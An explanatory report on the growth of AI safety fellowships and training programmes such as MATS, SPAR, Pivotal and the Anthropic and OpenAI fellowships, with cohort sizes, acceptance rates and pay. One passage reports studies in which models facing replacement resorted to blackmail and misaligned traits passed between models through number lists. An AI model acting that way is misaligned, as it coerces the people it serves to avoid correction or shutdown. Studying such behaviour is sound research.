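# The growth of AI safety fellowships and research training programmes, 2024–2026

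## What AI safety training programmes are and how people enter them

AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their builders and users intend, and how to prevent people from using them to do serious harm. Technical researchers trace how a model arrives at its outputs, test it for dangerous abilities, or design safeguards that would hold even if the model worked against them. Policy researchers study how governments and companies should handle the technology.

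Like most sciences, AI safety trains newcomers through doctorates, but since about 2021 it has also developed much shorter programmes. Some are taught courses, while others are fellowships, in which participants do research under a mentor for a fixed term. In spring 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run such programmes, counted more than 20 research fellowships and expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to go through them that year.

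### Short programmes and doctorates

The argument for a shorter route into the field than a doctorate is mainly that it saves time. A doctorate takes three to seven years depending on the country, which *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* treats as a serious drawback for anyone who expects very powerful AI soon. The essay adds that employers in machine learning and AI safety care more about good work than degrees. Admission rules in the field are consistent with this. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells applicants to its fellowship that they don't need a PhD, earlier machine learning experience or published papers.

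Adam Gleave disagrees in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, arguing that a doctorate is a strong way to learn to develop and judge research ideas, which research leads need to do, and that the field is short of research leads. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* responds to the worry about time by pointing out that a student can leave early if something better turns up, at the risk of upsetting a supervisor. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Gleave grants that a PhD is not the best preparation for most roles. They differ over which job a newcomer is aiming at and how many years the newcomer thinks are left.

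Kairos now estimates that its most promising participants need five to nine months to make a real contribution, down from the one to three years it expected when it started in mid-2024. The estimate covers a select group (roughly the top tenth in its largest programme) and is based on what staff have observed. Kairos attributes much of the change to people taking bigger risks, such as dropping out of university.

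### From online course to job

Kairos and Constellation describe a "well-worn trajectory" for researchers, which runs through four programmes: BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR and MATS. Each stands for a type.

BlueDot Impact is a non-profit that runs free online courses. In its *Technical AI Safety* course, participants read and write for two or three hours per unit, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call led by someone who knows the field. The course suits engineers, researchers and recent graduates who already know roughly how language models learn. Others can learn this from BlueDot's self-paced, two-hour introductory course. BlueDot recommends that everyone start with its 25-hour course on AI strategy, which is open to all.

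The next type of programme is the bootcamp, a short, intensive course in technical skills. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, brings around 30 people at a time to a shared office in London. They spend most days programming in pairs. They build a small language model, study its internals, train models by reinforcement learning, write tests for dangerous behaviour, and finish with a week-long project. Applicants need to code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability.

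Many people first try research through SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. It is remote and part-time, so students and people with jobs can take part. In *SPAR Spring 2026*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) advertised more than 130 projects, from interpretability to biosecurity, and noted that many successful participants had no research experience. *Mentor*, a 2025 listing for prospective supervisors, describes SPAR as a volunteer programme.

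Full-time fellowships require a bigger commitment. At MATS, a non-profit, fellows leave their job or studies for about three months to work on a project with a researcher from a company, institute or non-profit. MATS says it looks for people whom traditional pipelines might overlook, and it accepts policy professionals as well as technical researchers. Similar fellowships include Pivotal and LASR Labs, both in London, and Constellation's Astra Fellowship in Berkeley.

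AI companies now run their own fellowships. Anthropic's is for people with a strong technical background who want to move into safety research full-time, and over 35% of past fellows later joined Anthropic to work on safety. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship in April 2026 for outside researchers, including social scientists and privacy specialists. Its fellows get mentors and computing credits but no access to the company's internal systems.

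The next step is a job, usually as a junior researcher or engineer. Former ARENA participants, for instance, work at Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI models, and at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

| Programme | Type | Length | Place | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Online course | 30 hours over 6 days or 6 weeks | Online | None; free to take |
| ARENA, autumn 2026 | Bootcamp | 4–5 weeks | London | No stipend; housing, food and travel |
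| SPAR, spring 2026 | Part-time fellowship | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | Remote | Volunteer |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | Full-time fellowship | 9 weeks | London | £6,000 or £8,000, plus travel |
| MATS, winter 2027 | Full-time fellowship | 12 weeks | Berkeley or London | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
| LASR Labs, summer 2026 | Full-time fellowship | 13 weeks | London | £11,000, plus food and travel |
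| Astra, 2026 | Full-time fellowship | 5 months | Berkeley | $8,400 a month |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | Company fellowship | 4 months | Berkeley, London or remote | $3,850 a week |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Company fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Berkeley or remote | Monthly stipend |

Anthropic's weekly rate comes to about $16,700 a month, roughly two and a half times the MATS stipend, though MATS also provides housing and food. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, who must already have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada. MATS helps its fellows get US visas.

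People don't have to take the programmes in order. MATS welcomes applicants with no AI safety experience, according to its *Autumn 2026* page. Many people also apply to several programmes in one season. Someone who applies to SPAR, MATS and Pivotal in the same winter is counted three times, so adding up the programmes' application totals overstates how many people want to enter the field.

### One applicant's round

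Marta, a hypothetical software engineer with no research experience, applies to MATS for the cohort that starts in January 2027. Before applications close on 6 September 2026, she chooses the Empirical track, one of seven broad areas. She describes her background, writes two answers of 200 to 600 words, names two referees and takes a 20-minute reasoning test on numbers, probability and spatial problems. MATS suggests setting aside a few hours for the application. MATS can disqualify applicants who use a language model where the instructions do not allow one.

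Applicants who advance take one or two standard assessments of research judgement and coding in September. The coding test alone takes three to five hours. Those who pass then choose which streams to apply to. A stream is a line of research led by one mentor or team, who selects its fellows. MATS compares this step to applying to PhD supervisors and doesn't limit how many streams an applicant may try.

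From October, mentors choose among the applicants. They read the applications to their streams, often interview people or set a work test (a small sample of the job), and rank their preferred applicants. Marta ranks the streams. A matching process combines the rankings, and offers go out by mid-November. A good applicant can easily be rejected at this stage. SPAR's *Advice for applying*, written for a programme where mentors also choose, warns that mentors often have more strong applicants than openings and that many want a very specific skill.

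Marta gets an offer and starts on 19 January. She works 40 hours a week, including at least an hour with her mentor, writes a research plan and presents a poster at the end. She can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. In the summer 2026 programme, MATS based extension decisions on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's research plan and poster. Without an extension, Marta would be looking for work in April 2027. With a full 12 months, she would finish in late April 2028, nearly 20 months after she applied. A surge of applicants in one autumn can therefore take from seven months to well over a year and a half to reach employers.

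Other programmes use lighter versions of this selection process. ARENA asks applicants to fill in a form, which should take no more than 90 minutes, and to complete a coding assessment and a video interview. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* page listed the last decisions for its spring 2026 round less than four weeks after the closing date. Anthropic checks references early, then holds technical assessments and interviews, and ends with a research discussion.

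### What counts as an application

Anyone who submits the first form counts as a first-stage applicant. Someone who gives up halfway through the coding test may not count as having completed an application, depending on how the programme defines completion. Applicants receive an offer when both a mentor and the programme accept them. A place is filled when the person starts the programme, and some people with offers go elsewhere.

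The same admissions round can look twice as selective depending on how its acceptance rate is calculated. In an invented example, 1,000 people send the first form, 600 finish every stage, 60 get offers and 50 accept. Dividing the 50 places filled by the 1,000 first-stage applicants gives an acceptance rate of 5%, while dividing the 60 offers by the 600 completed applications gives 10%.

SPAR's acceptance rate also depends on whether one counts people or applications to projects. Counting people, SPAR's autumn 2025 round accepted 13% of those who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If each accepted person counts as one success, the rate per project application was between 3.3% and 5.5% for people who applied to six to ten projects, compared with at least 6.5% for those who applied to one or two. These figures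 don't prove that applying to more projects improves a person's chances, since people who do so may be stronger or keener candidates. The most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five.

About 75% of MATS fellows continue into an extension, and more than 80% of those who apply for one get it. These figures are compatible because some fellows never apply.

Programmes also change their application forms and stipends, which can change the number of applicants even when interest in AI safety has not changed. For summer 2026, MATS shortened its form so that most people finished in one to two hours; for winter 2027, it told applicants to expect a few hours. Its stipend for a 12-week programme rose from $15,000 in summer 2026 to $19,200 in winter 2027. Some applicants in each round were rejected in the previous one. MATS lets returning applicants fill in the new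 form from their old one, and says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

### History: the starting point in 2022

Before 2024, the programmes were much smaller and easier to get into. MATS had been running since late 2021 and accepted 33% of applicants in its first open round, in summer 2022. Longterm Wiki, an unsigned reference site, puts its total at 213 fellows by May 2024. BlueDot Impact reports 450 applications and 342 offers for its 2022 alignment course, so about three in four applicants got in. Two years later, BlueDot judged that 123 of those people were working more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start. It credited the course with the careers of about 20 of them, who had shown no plan to enter the field when they applied, and thought it had sped up another 85, most of whom were already trying to get in. BlueDot calculates its results as though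 everyone with an offer took the course, but admits that it can only guess at attendance that year.

### Jump or steady rise, and room for how many

Kairos, which runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for the programme's most recent round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people.

Applications may have jumped after particular advances in AI, or they may have been climbing all along. The relevant advances are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have been public since September 2024, and AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code. Kairos reports that many applicants say recent events, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, prompted their interest. This is evidence for a jump, though a fairly late one. But two counts six months apart are not enough to distinguish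 a sudden jump from growth that was already fast. That would require a longer series that counts the same thing each time.

The programme had 500 places for 6,000 applications, a little over 8%. That rate could reflect a shortage of mentors or a shortage of applicants who were ready for them, so it doesn't show how many entrants the field could take in. Kairos's impression is that many more of the applications now look weak, while the number of strong ones has grown more slowly.

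## Cohort sizes at independent research fellowships

MATS, SPAR and Pivotal are independent fellowships, meaning that no AI company runs them. All three have grown since 2024, at very different speeds. MATS went from roughly 150 places a year to roughly 300, mainly by adding a third cohort. SPAR more than doubled its intake in about a year by taking on more projects. SPAR has 500 places, compared with the 98 that MATS filled in summer 2025, but SPAR is remote and part-time, while MATS is full-time and mostly in person.

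| Programme and round | Places | Mentors or projects | What the number of places counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 mentors | Participants |
| MATS, summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 mentors | Participants |
| MATS, winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 mentors | Acceptances, against a plan of 80 |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 98 | 57 mentors | Participants |
| MATS, winter 2026 | 87 | Over 50 mentors | Participants |
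| MATS, summer 2026 | 120 | 100 mentors | Plan |
| MATS, autumn 2026 and winter 2027 | 100 or more each | 50 or more mentors each | Usual cohort size, from a job notice |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | Over 200 | Over 80 projects | Plan |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | About 340 | 137 projects | Estimate from the number of projects |
| SPAR, latest round of 2026 | Over 500 | – | Plan |
| Pivotal, all of 2024 | 15 | – | Places |
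| Pivotal, all of 2025 | 38 | – | Places |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | About 25 | – | Plan |

### MATS, cohort by cohort

MATS began 2024 with a cohort of 63 scholars, as it then called its fellows, and 20 mentors. That summer it had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, at least four of them in governance, according to MATS's alumni profile *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*. In summer 2025 MATS had 98 fellows and 57 mentors. The winter 2026 cohort had 87 fellows and more than 50 mentors, according to MATS's write-up of its closing symposium.

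MATS's winter cohorts are smaller than its summer ones, so the drop from 98 to 87 does not mean that the programme was shrinking. Winter cohorts went from 63 to 77 to 87, and summer cohorts from about 90 to 98 to a planned 120, both growing by 15 to 18% a year on average. Completed applications grew faster, rising by 87% between 2024 and 2026 while summer places rose by a third, according to figures in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*.

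The research phase lengthened from 10 weeks in summer 2025 to 12 weeks in summer 2026, so the total fellowship time offered grew faster than the number of places. Places rose by 22%, while total time rose by 47%, from 980 to 1,440 fellow-weeks.

MATS sets a target size for a cohort before it chooses the people, and for winter 2024–25 it aimed for 80 scholars. Twelve advisors from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and funders rated prospective mentors from 1 to 10 and suggested how many scholars each should have. MATS accepted mentors rated 7 or more, plus some rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It set these cut-offs partly to meet the target of 80. Some mentors took fewer scholars than they were offered, so MATS gave the spare places to other mentors and added more from its waiting list, but it still ended up three scholars short. Cohort size therefore mostly reflects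 how many people MATS wants and whom it trusts to supervise them, and is a poor guide to how many good applicants there were.

The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows. MATS had about three fellows per mentor in early 2024 and 1.7 in summer 2025, and it planned for 1.2 in summer 2026. In summer 2026 it ran a shared "megastream", in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitched projects. Fellows had about a week to try projects out before stating their preferences. Some projects had several mentors, so the low ratio doesn't mean that nearly every fellow had their own mentor, and the 100 mentors probably include people who helped with a single project. By contrast, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had worked with about 60 MATS scholars by then, equal to more than a tenth of all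 MATS alumni.

MATS planned 120 places for summer 2026. In an analysis of how it selected that cohort, MATS (2026) reports about 120 offers and a waiting list of about 63, and says that three streams dropped out before or during the programme. MATS gave its alumni total as 527 when it advertised the autumn 2026 cohort and 631 when it advertised winter 2027. Most of the 104 new alumni should come from the summer cohort, so MATS may have filled fewer than 120 places. This is only a rough check, because anyone doing MATS for a second time would not add to the total, and MATS may not have kept the two totals equally up to date.

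Applicants can also be accepted into a MATS stream without becoming MATS fellows. According to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on an academic mailing list, Nanda planned a five-week online training phase in February and March for about 32 people, only some of whom would go on to the full summer programme.

MATS advertised dates, pay and tracks for autumn 2026 and winter 2027, but no cohort size. The best guide is a job notice in which MATS described the workload as three or more cycles a year, each with at least 100 fellows and 50 mentors. That makes 100 fellows a reasonable estimate for the autumn cohort.

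### A third cohort and two new tracks

From 2024 until summer 2026, MATS ran two cohorts a year. Its first autumn cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December 2026, and MATS described it as part of a move to three fellowships a year. The next cohort starts in January 2027, and MATS has scheduled the summer cohort for 1 June to 20 August.

Applications for autumn 2026 closed on 7 June, three months before those for winter 2027, so someone who missed out on the autumn cohort could soon apply for the winter one. Applications for summer 2027 open on 17 December. If everyone applied to every round, moving from two rounds a year to three would produce 50% more applications from the same people.

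MATS has also rearranged its subjects. In winter 2024–25 it had five tracks:

- 24 scholars worked on oversight and control, which covers supervising models and limiting the harm they could do.
- 18 worked on interpretability.
- 17 worked on evaluations.
- 10 worked on agency, the theory of how agents behave and cooperate.
- 8 worked on governance.

By autumn 2026 MATS had seven tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding & Field-Building. Interpretability, evaluations and oversight now all fall mainly under Empirical, so the track totals don't show how much each of those subjects has grown. The posters from winter 2026 give a rough idea of the mix shortly before the change. Fellows presented 17 on interpretability, 13 on oversight and control, eight on governance and strategy, six each on agency and evaluations, and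 four on security. Many fellows worked in teams, so the share of posters on a subject may differ from the share of fellows who worked on it.

MATS added two tracks in autumn 2026, Biosecurity and Founding & Field-Building. One biosecurity stream works on physical defences against engineered pathogens, such as stockpiles of protective equipment. Another uses mathematical models to compare ways of limiting pandemics, including a pandemic started with help from AI. The founding track is for people who want to launch organisations or programmes. Few epidemiologists or would-be founders had an obvious reason to apply before, so if applications rise from the autumn 2026 round onwards, the new tracks may account for part of the increase.

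### How much each kind of growth added

MATS has now enlarged its cohorts, run more of them, and started a new programme. The yearly totals below count each winter cohort in the year when most of it took place.

| Year | Winter | Summer | Autumn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 63 | About 90 | – | About 153 |
| 2025 | 77 | 98 | – | 175 |
| 2026 | 87 | 120 planned | About 100 | About 307 |

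The annual total rose by about 154 places between 2024 and 2026. Larger winter and summer cohorts account for 54 of these (24 in winter and 30 in summer), and the autumn cohort added the other 100, about two-thirds of the growth. MATS may have filled only 104 places in summer 2026, and the autumn cohort may have had as few as 87 fellows or as many as 120. Across these possibilities, the autumn cohort accounts for between 62% and 76% of the growth.

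Most of the growth came in 2026, when the total rose by about 75%, compared with 14% in 2025. If MATS runs three cohorts of 100 to 120 fellows in 2027, it will have 300 to 360 places, so another rise on that scale would need much bigger cohorts or a fourth cohort.

The MATS Residency, which starts in early 2027, will take up to 30 people a year in three intakes, according to MATS. At full size, it would add about a tenth to the 2026 MATS total. No new programmes added to the MATS total before 2027.

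New programmes have probably mattered much more across the whole field. Kairos and Constellation counted 20 or more research fellowships, all launched over the past few years. In June 2026 the two groups started the Generator Residency, for 15 to 30 people who want to run projects and organisations rather than do research.

### More projects at SPAR

SPAR has grown by offering more projects, roughly tripling the number in two rounds. For autumn 2025, it had more than 80 projects, nearly double the previous round, and expected to accept over 200 people. For spring 2026, it advertised about 50% more projects than in autumn and said that it had not changed its admission bar for mentors. Its online list for that round reached 137 projects.

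About 58 of the spring projects covered alignment, evaluations and control, about 45 covered policy and governance, and about 21 covered security. Biosecurity, a new subject, had 11. These figures overlap because a project can have several subject labels. The number of projects also differs from the number of mentors, because some projects had two or more mentors and one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offered three projects.

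SPAR's autumn 2025 plan works out at about 2.5 people per project, and at that rate 137 projects would take about 340 people. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 in the latest round. If these figures are about right, SPAR's intake grew to two and a half times its size in a year, while MATS's summer cohort grew by about a fifth. SPAR can expand this quickly partly because it runs online and doesn't have to provide housing or desks.

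### Pivotal and GovAI

Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, an increase of 153%. MATS, a much larger programme, grew by only 14% in the same year but added 22 places, almost as many as Pivotal's 23.

Pivotal counted 129 alumni from its first seven cohorts, an average of 18 per cohort. It planned a larger cohort of about 25 fellows for the programme that began on 29 June 2026. Fellows can apply for extensions of up to six months, and about 90% of applicants in the previous cohort received one.

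GovAI, a research organisation that studies how governments and companies should manage AI, has run three-month fellowships in summer and winter. According to its *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*, the fellowships are for people early in their careers and for established professionals new to AI governance.

### Testing the estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows

Kairos and Constellation's estimate for 2026 covers about 20 research fellowships. They estimate that about seven fellowships for non-research roles account for another 300 or so people.

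They are well placed to make the estimate, since both run fellowships and had spoken to about 30 senior leaders in the field over the previous six months. But their post also argues that the field has many routes for researchers and too few for generalists, and a high count of research fellows supports that argument. The post does not list the fellowships it counted, so the only way to check the number is to add up what individual programmes report.

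The 2026 rounds offer about 307 places at MATS, 840 at SPAR and 25 in Pivotal's summer cohort, a total of about 1,170, or roughly half of the estimate.

The remainder would have to come from about 17 other fellowships, probably including GovAI, LASR Labs, Astra, ERA in Cambridge, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS). Together they would need to offer between 830 and 1,330 places, an average of 49 to 78 each. Pivotal had 38 in all of 2025, so either the typical programme among the 17 is much larger than that, or a few are very large. Company fellowships such as Anthropic's could fill part of the gap if Kairos and Constellation included them. A total of 2,000 seems plausible, but 2,500 less so.

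The estimate almost certainly includes SPAR's part-time places, because without them the other programmes would need to average 90 to 120 places a year each, about the size of a MATS cohort.

There are also fewer people than places, because anyone who does two programmes in the same year takes up two places. Kairos and Constellation's standard route into research runs through SPAR and then MATS, and Pivotal says some of its alumni have gone on to Anthropic's fellowship. Some people may also be counted twice within MATS. Longterm Wiki's figure of 213 fellows by May 2024, plus the next four cohorts, comes to 565, but MATS gave its alumni total as 527. Repeat fellows could explain the difference of 38, although the starting figure could also be wrong. Double counting can't explain why the total number of places falls short of Kairos and Constellation's estimate. If they meant 2,000 to 2,500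 different people, the missing programmes would have to be even larger.

Counting extension places could inflate a total further. MATS has about 80 fellows in each six-month extension cohort, according to its job notice *Extension Program Manager* (2026). That makes about 160 extension places a year, all for people who have already done the main programme, so adding them to the 307 main places would count many people twice. But if extension fellows work full-time, they do about 80 person-years of research a year, more than the 60 to 70 from the 307 main places, which last 10 to 12 weeks each.

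SPAR looks much smaller when measured by working time rather than number of places. A 12-week MATS place at 40 hours a week comes to 480 hours. A SPAR place takes 5 to 20 hours a week for about 13 weeks, or 65 to 260 hours. SPAR's 840 places in 2026 therefore equal 110 to 460 MATS places in working time. At the midpoint of 12.5 hours a week, the figure is about 280, slightly fewer than MATS offered that year, although SPAR had nearly three times as many places.

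## Fellowships run by AI companies

Anthropic probably runs the largest AI safety fellowship at any company. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, compared with about 480 places at MATS across 2025 and 2026. OpenAI scheduled its first cohort for September 2026. Neither company has published application numbers, so their programmes help to show how many places the field offers, but not whether interest in them jumped.

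### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic launched its programme in December 2024, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. For the initial pilot, Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months of full-time work from mid-March 2025, and hoped that each would finish a paper as first or joint first author. It mainly wanted mid-career technical professionals who were considering a switch to safety research. Its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and the fellowship formalised such collaborations. Fellows were not Anthropic employees.

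Anthropic changed the format in August 2025, asking applicants for at least two months of full-time work and ideally six. For 2026 it set the length at four months, with a possible extension, and scheduled cohorts for May and July. It then added one for late September, and the next starts in January 2027. People can now apply at any time, but Anthropic set an 18 October deadline for the January cohort.

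Anthropic hasn't published the size of any cohort since the pilot. Its notices point to only four rounds between the pilot and the end of September 2026. If there were no others and the pilot filled all 15 places, the later cohorts must have averaged at least 46 fellows to reach the total of 200, or about 62 if that total leaves out the September cohort. On those assumptions, Anthropic offered at least 120 places in 2026. That would fill between a tenth and a fifth of the gap in Kairos and Constellation's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows, if they counted Anthropic's programme.

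Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor. For the May and July cohorts, Anthropic named 15 possible mentors, including Jan Leike, who used to co-lead a safety team at OpenAI. Fellows mostly use openly available models and public interfaces.

In one project, fellows put 16 leading models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict between goals, some models from each developer resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. Other fellows studied what they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, but only when both models came from the same base model.

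Anthropic uses some of this work directly in its products. One early fellow developed a method that needs only a handful of examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic made the method a key part of its protections for models that could help people do serious harm.

### Pay, computing budgets and Constellation

Anthropic gave its 2026 fellows a weekly stipend of $3,850 and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, that comes to roughly $127,000 per fellow ($67,000 in stipend and $60,000 for computing), not counting benefits and mentors' time. For January 2027, Anthropic raised the stipend in its economics and policy track by a fifth, to $4,615 a week.

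Anthropic's advantage over independent programmes is mostly in pay. The Astra Fellowship has the same research budget as Anthropic's, about $15,000 a month, but its stipend is half as large. MATS gave its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month on top of their living costs, and another $8,000 for computing. The difference may matter little to a newcomer who can live on a MATS stipend, but it probably matters to someone in mid-career with a mortgage, the kind of person Anthropic had in mind for the pilot.

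Constellation, which runs Astra, also manages applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship and runs the Berkeley workspace that Anthropic's fellows use. OpenAI's fellows can work at Constellation too, and OpenAI directs questions about applications to a Constellation email address. Constellation therefore deals with candidates for three well-paid fellowships. Many people probably apply to more than one, and Constellation may be the only organisation that could count how many separate people are applying.

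### Papers and jobs

Anthropic reports what share of its fellows publish research and what share it later hires. Both shares have fallen as the programme has grown, but Anthropic has also changed what it counts.

| Where the figures appeared | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, programme page for May and July 2026 | Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers | Over 40% of the first cohort joined full-time |
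| Anthropic, job notice for May and July 2026 | Over 80% in previous cohorts produced papers | Over 40% in previous cohorts received a full-time offer |
| Anthropic, job notice for July 2026 onwards | Over 80% in one earlier cohort produced papers | 25–50% in previous cohorts received a full-time offer |
| Anthropic, programme page for January 2027 | Over 65% of all fellows published work | Over 35% of past fellows joined to work full-time on safety |

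If the first cohort had 15 fellows, "over 80%" means that at least 13 published papers, while 65% of 200 fellows is 130. The number who published is therefore much higher, although the share is lower.

Timing could explain part of the fall. Anthropic seems to count everyone who has taken part, and recent fellows have had little time to publish. If 40 of the 200 fellows were too new to have published, the 130 who had would make up 81% of the remaining 160. The two figures also may not measure quite the same thing, since a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it. But timing and wording may not explain the whole fall. In its notice for the May and July cohorts, Anthropic applied the 80% figure to its "previous cohorts", but by April 2026 it was applying the figure to only one of them, which suggests that at least one other cohort had fallen short.

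The job figures are harder to compare because the early 40% figure covers everyone who joined Anthropic full-time, while the later 35% covers only those who joined to work on safety. The range of 25–50% for job offers may not reflect a decline, since the first cohort's figure of a little over 40% falls within it, but it suggests that in some cohorts only about a quarter of fellows got an offer.

The number of fellows hired can rise even as the share falls. In a first cohort of 15, "over 40%" would be at least seven people, while a quarter of a 46-person cohort is 11 or 12. Thirty-five per cent of all 200 fellows would be 70 people, although the true number could be lower because Anthropic's figure covers only past cohorts. The share may have fallen because Anthropic had fewer openings per fellow or because more fellows preferred to work elsewhere, so the decline doesn't show that later fellows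 were weaker.

### Tracks beyond safety

Anthropic first widened the programme by adding a separate security fellowship with the same January 2026 deadline as the safety fellowship, and asked applicants to choose one of the two. It looked for people motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from AI for both fellowships.

The next expansion went further. For cohorts from July 2026, Anthropic offered five tracks:

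- AI safety
- AI security
- Machine learning systems and performance
- Reinforcement learning
- Economics and societal impacts

By September, the University of Southern California's engineering school was advertising the economics track to its students as the Anthropic Institute Fellows, with a focus on economics and policy (USC Viterbi, 2026).

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding good results. Some projects in that track involve building practice tasks related to safety. Others involve improving the training data or building tasks that make Claude more capable in the fellow's area of expertise. Anthropic describes some fellows' projects as "capabilities-focused". Constellation supports the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic supports the capabilities-focused fellows directly.

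The number of Anthropic fellows no longer shows how many people are training in safety, because tracks outside safety and security began taking fellows in July 2026. Most of the first 200 fellows probably worked on safety or security, but later totals will be much more mixed. An application total for mid-2026 would not measure interest in safety either, because all five tracks used one application system and Anthropic considered candidates for every track by default. Anthropic said it was working to separate the capabilities applications from the rest.

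Two newer schemes are for more experienced people and pay much more. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, a job notice from autumn 2026, offered $100,000 to $167,000 for four months to people with a doctorate or similar research experience in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. Fellows test and improve how well Claude reasons in their field, using some of Anthropic's internal evaluation tools. Crawford (2026) described the scheme for law professors in *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic* in mid-October, 12 days before applications closed. The notice mentions AI safety as one subject, but much of the work is making Claude better at hard questions in general.

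The Anthropic Residency, by contrast, is meant to bring professors, technical founders and senior engineers into safety work. They can stay for six weeks, three months or six months, are paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and don't need a background in machine learning. Anthropic argues that, as models improve, success in the field increasingly depends on choosing worthwhile problems and planning how to tackle them. Gleave proposed addressing the shortage of research leads with more doctorates, whereas Anthropic is trying to hire people who already have the experience.

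A count of Anthropic's safety fellows should also exclude Claude Corps, which does not train safety researchers. The programme places 1,000 people in non-profits for a year (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic is spending $150M to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits*).

### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI opened applications for its pilot on 6 April 2026 and closed them on 3 May. It promised decisions by 25 July and scheduled the programme to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, gives the programme's length as six months, but the dates span just under five.

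OpenAI's priorities include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy protection, oversight of AI agents, and misuse that could do severe harm. OpenAI expects fellows to produce something substantial by the end of the programme, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Its announcement did not include the number of places or the size of the stipend, so the programme can't be included in a count of places or compared with Anthropic's on pay.

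The announcement drew criticism because of its timing. A few hours earlier, *The New Yorker* had reported that OpenAI had dissolved two internal safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its US tax filings. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* covered both stories together and added that OpenAI had disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. It also pointed out that the fellowship keeps outside researchers separate from the company and does not rebuild its internal teams.

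The timing is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. The company had already fixed the dates and arranged a workspace with Constellation, so it can't have put the fellowship together in a few hours, though it may have chosen that day to announce it. The point about arm's length is stronger, because fellows without access to internal systems can test OpenAI's public models and develop general methods but cannot examine an unreleased model or check how the company trains one. Anthropic's fellows also mostly work with outside tools, but Anthropic presents its fellowship as a possible route into its safety teams and has hired many of its fellows, while OpenAI's announcement did not mention jobs.

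### Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute

Neither Google DeepMind nor the UK's AI Security Institute appears to run a comparable safety fellowship. Google DeepMind's researchers instead mentor at MATS, as do researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mentoring lets a company help train people and assess them over an extended period without running admissions or paying stipends itself.

The AI Security Institute hires people trained by other organisations, including fellows from Astra's first cohort. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also hired from that cohort, as have Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Over 80% of the cohort now work full-time in AI safety, according to the *Astra Fellowship* page.

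### The objection that training feeds capability companies

Supporters of company fellowships point to the pay, the computing budget and the chance of a job. Mentors at a company also know what problems its safety teams are struggling with. This helps explain how a fellow's work on jailbreaks ended up protecting Anthropic's models. In August 2025, a member of Anthropic's safety staff said that the fellowship and MATS were probably the company's main sources of recruits for safety roles.

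Critics object that these fellowships supply talented people to Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable models in the world. Anyone who thinks this work is dangerous has reason to worry about that. When a grantmaker praised the returns on training programmes, one critic asked what the talent was for and suggested that the returns might even be negative if the programmes were recruiting for Anthropic.

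Another commenter replied that 80% of MATS alumni were working on AI safety and 10% on capabilities, meaning work to make AI more powerful. The commenter thought 10% was still too high but that the programme probably did more good than harm. They were also uneasy that 27% of alumni worked at AI companies, even if they did safety work there.

For critics who worry that trainees will go on to build more powerful models, the relevant figure is that eight alumni work on safety for every one who works on capabilities. The programme would do net harm only if the average capabilities researcher did more than eight times as much harm as the average safety researcher did good. This calculation attributes every alumnus's career to MATS, but some of the 80% in safety and the 10% in capabilities would have done the same work without the programme.

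The figures are much less useful for assessing concerns about the companies themselves, because they classify people by the work they do. A safety researcher at Anthropic can therefore be among the 80%. Some critics think that safety research at such a company mainly makes its products easier to sell and improves its reputation, so they would count part of the 80% in the opposite category.

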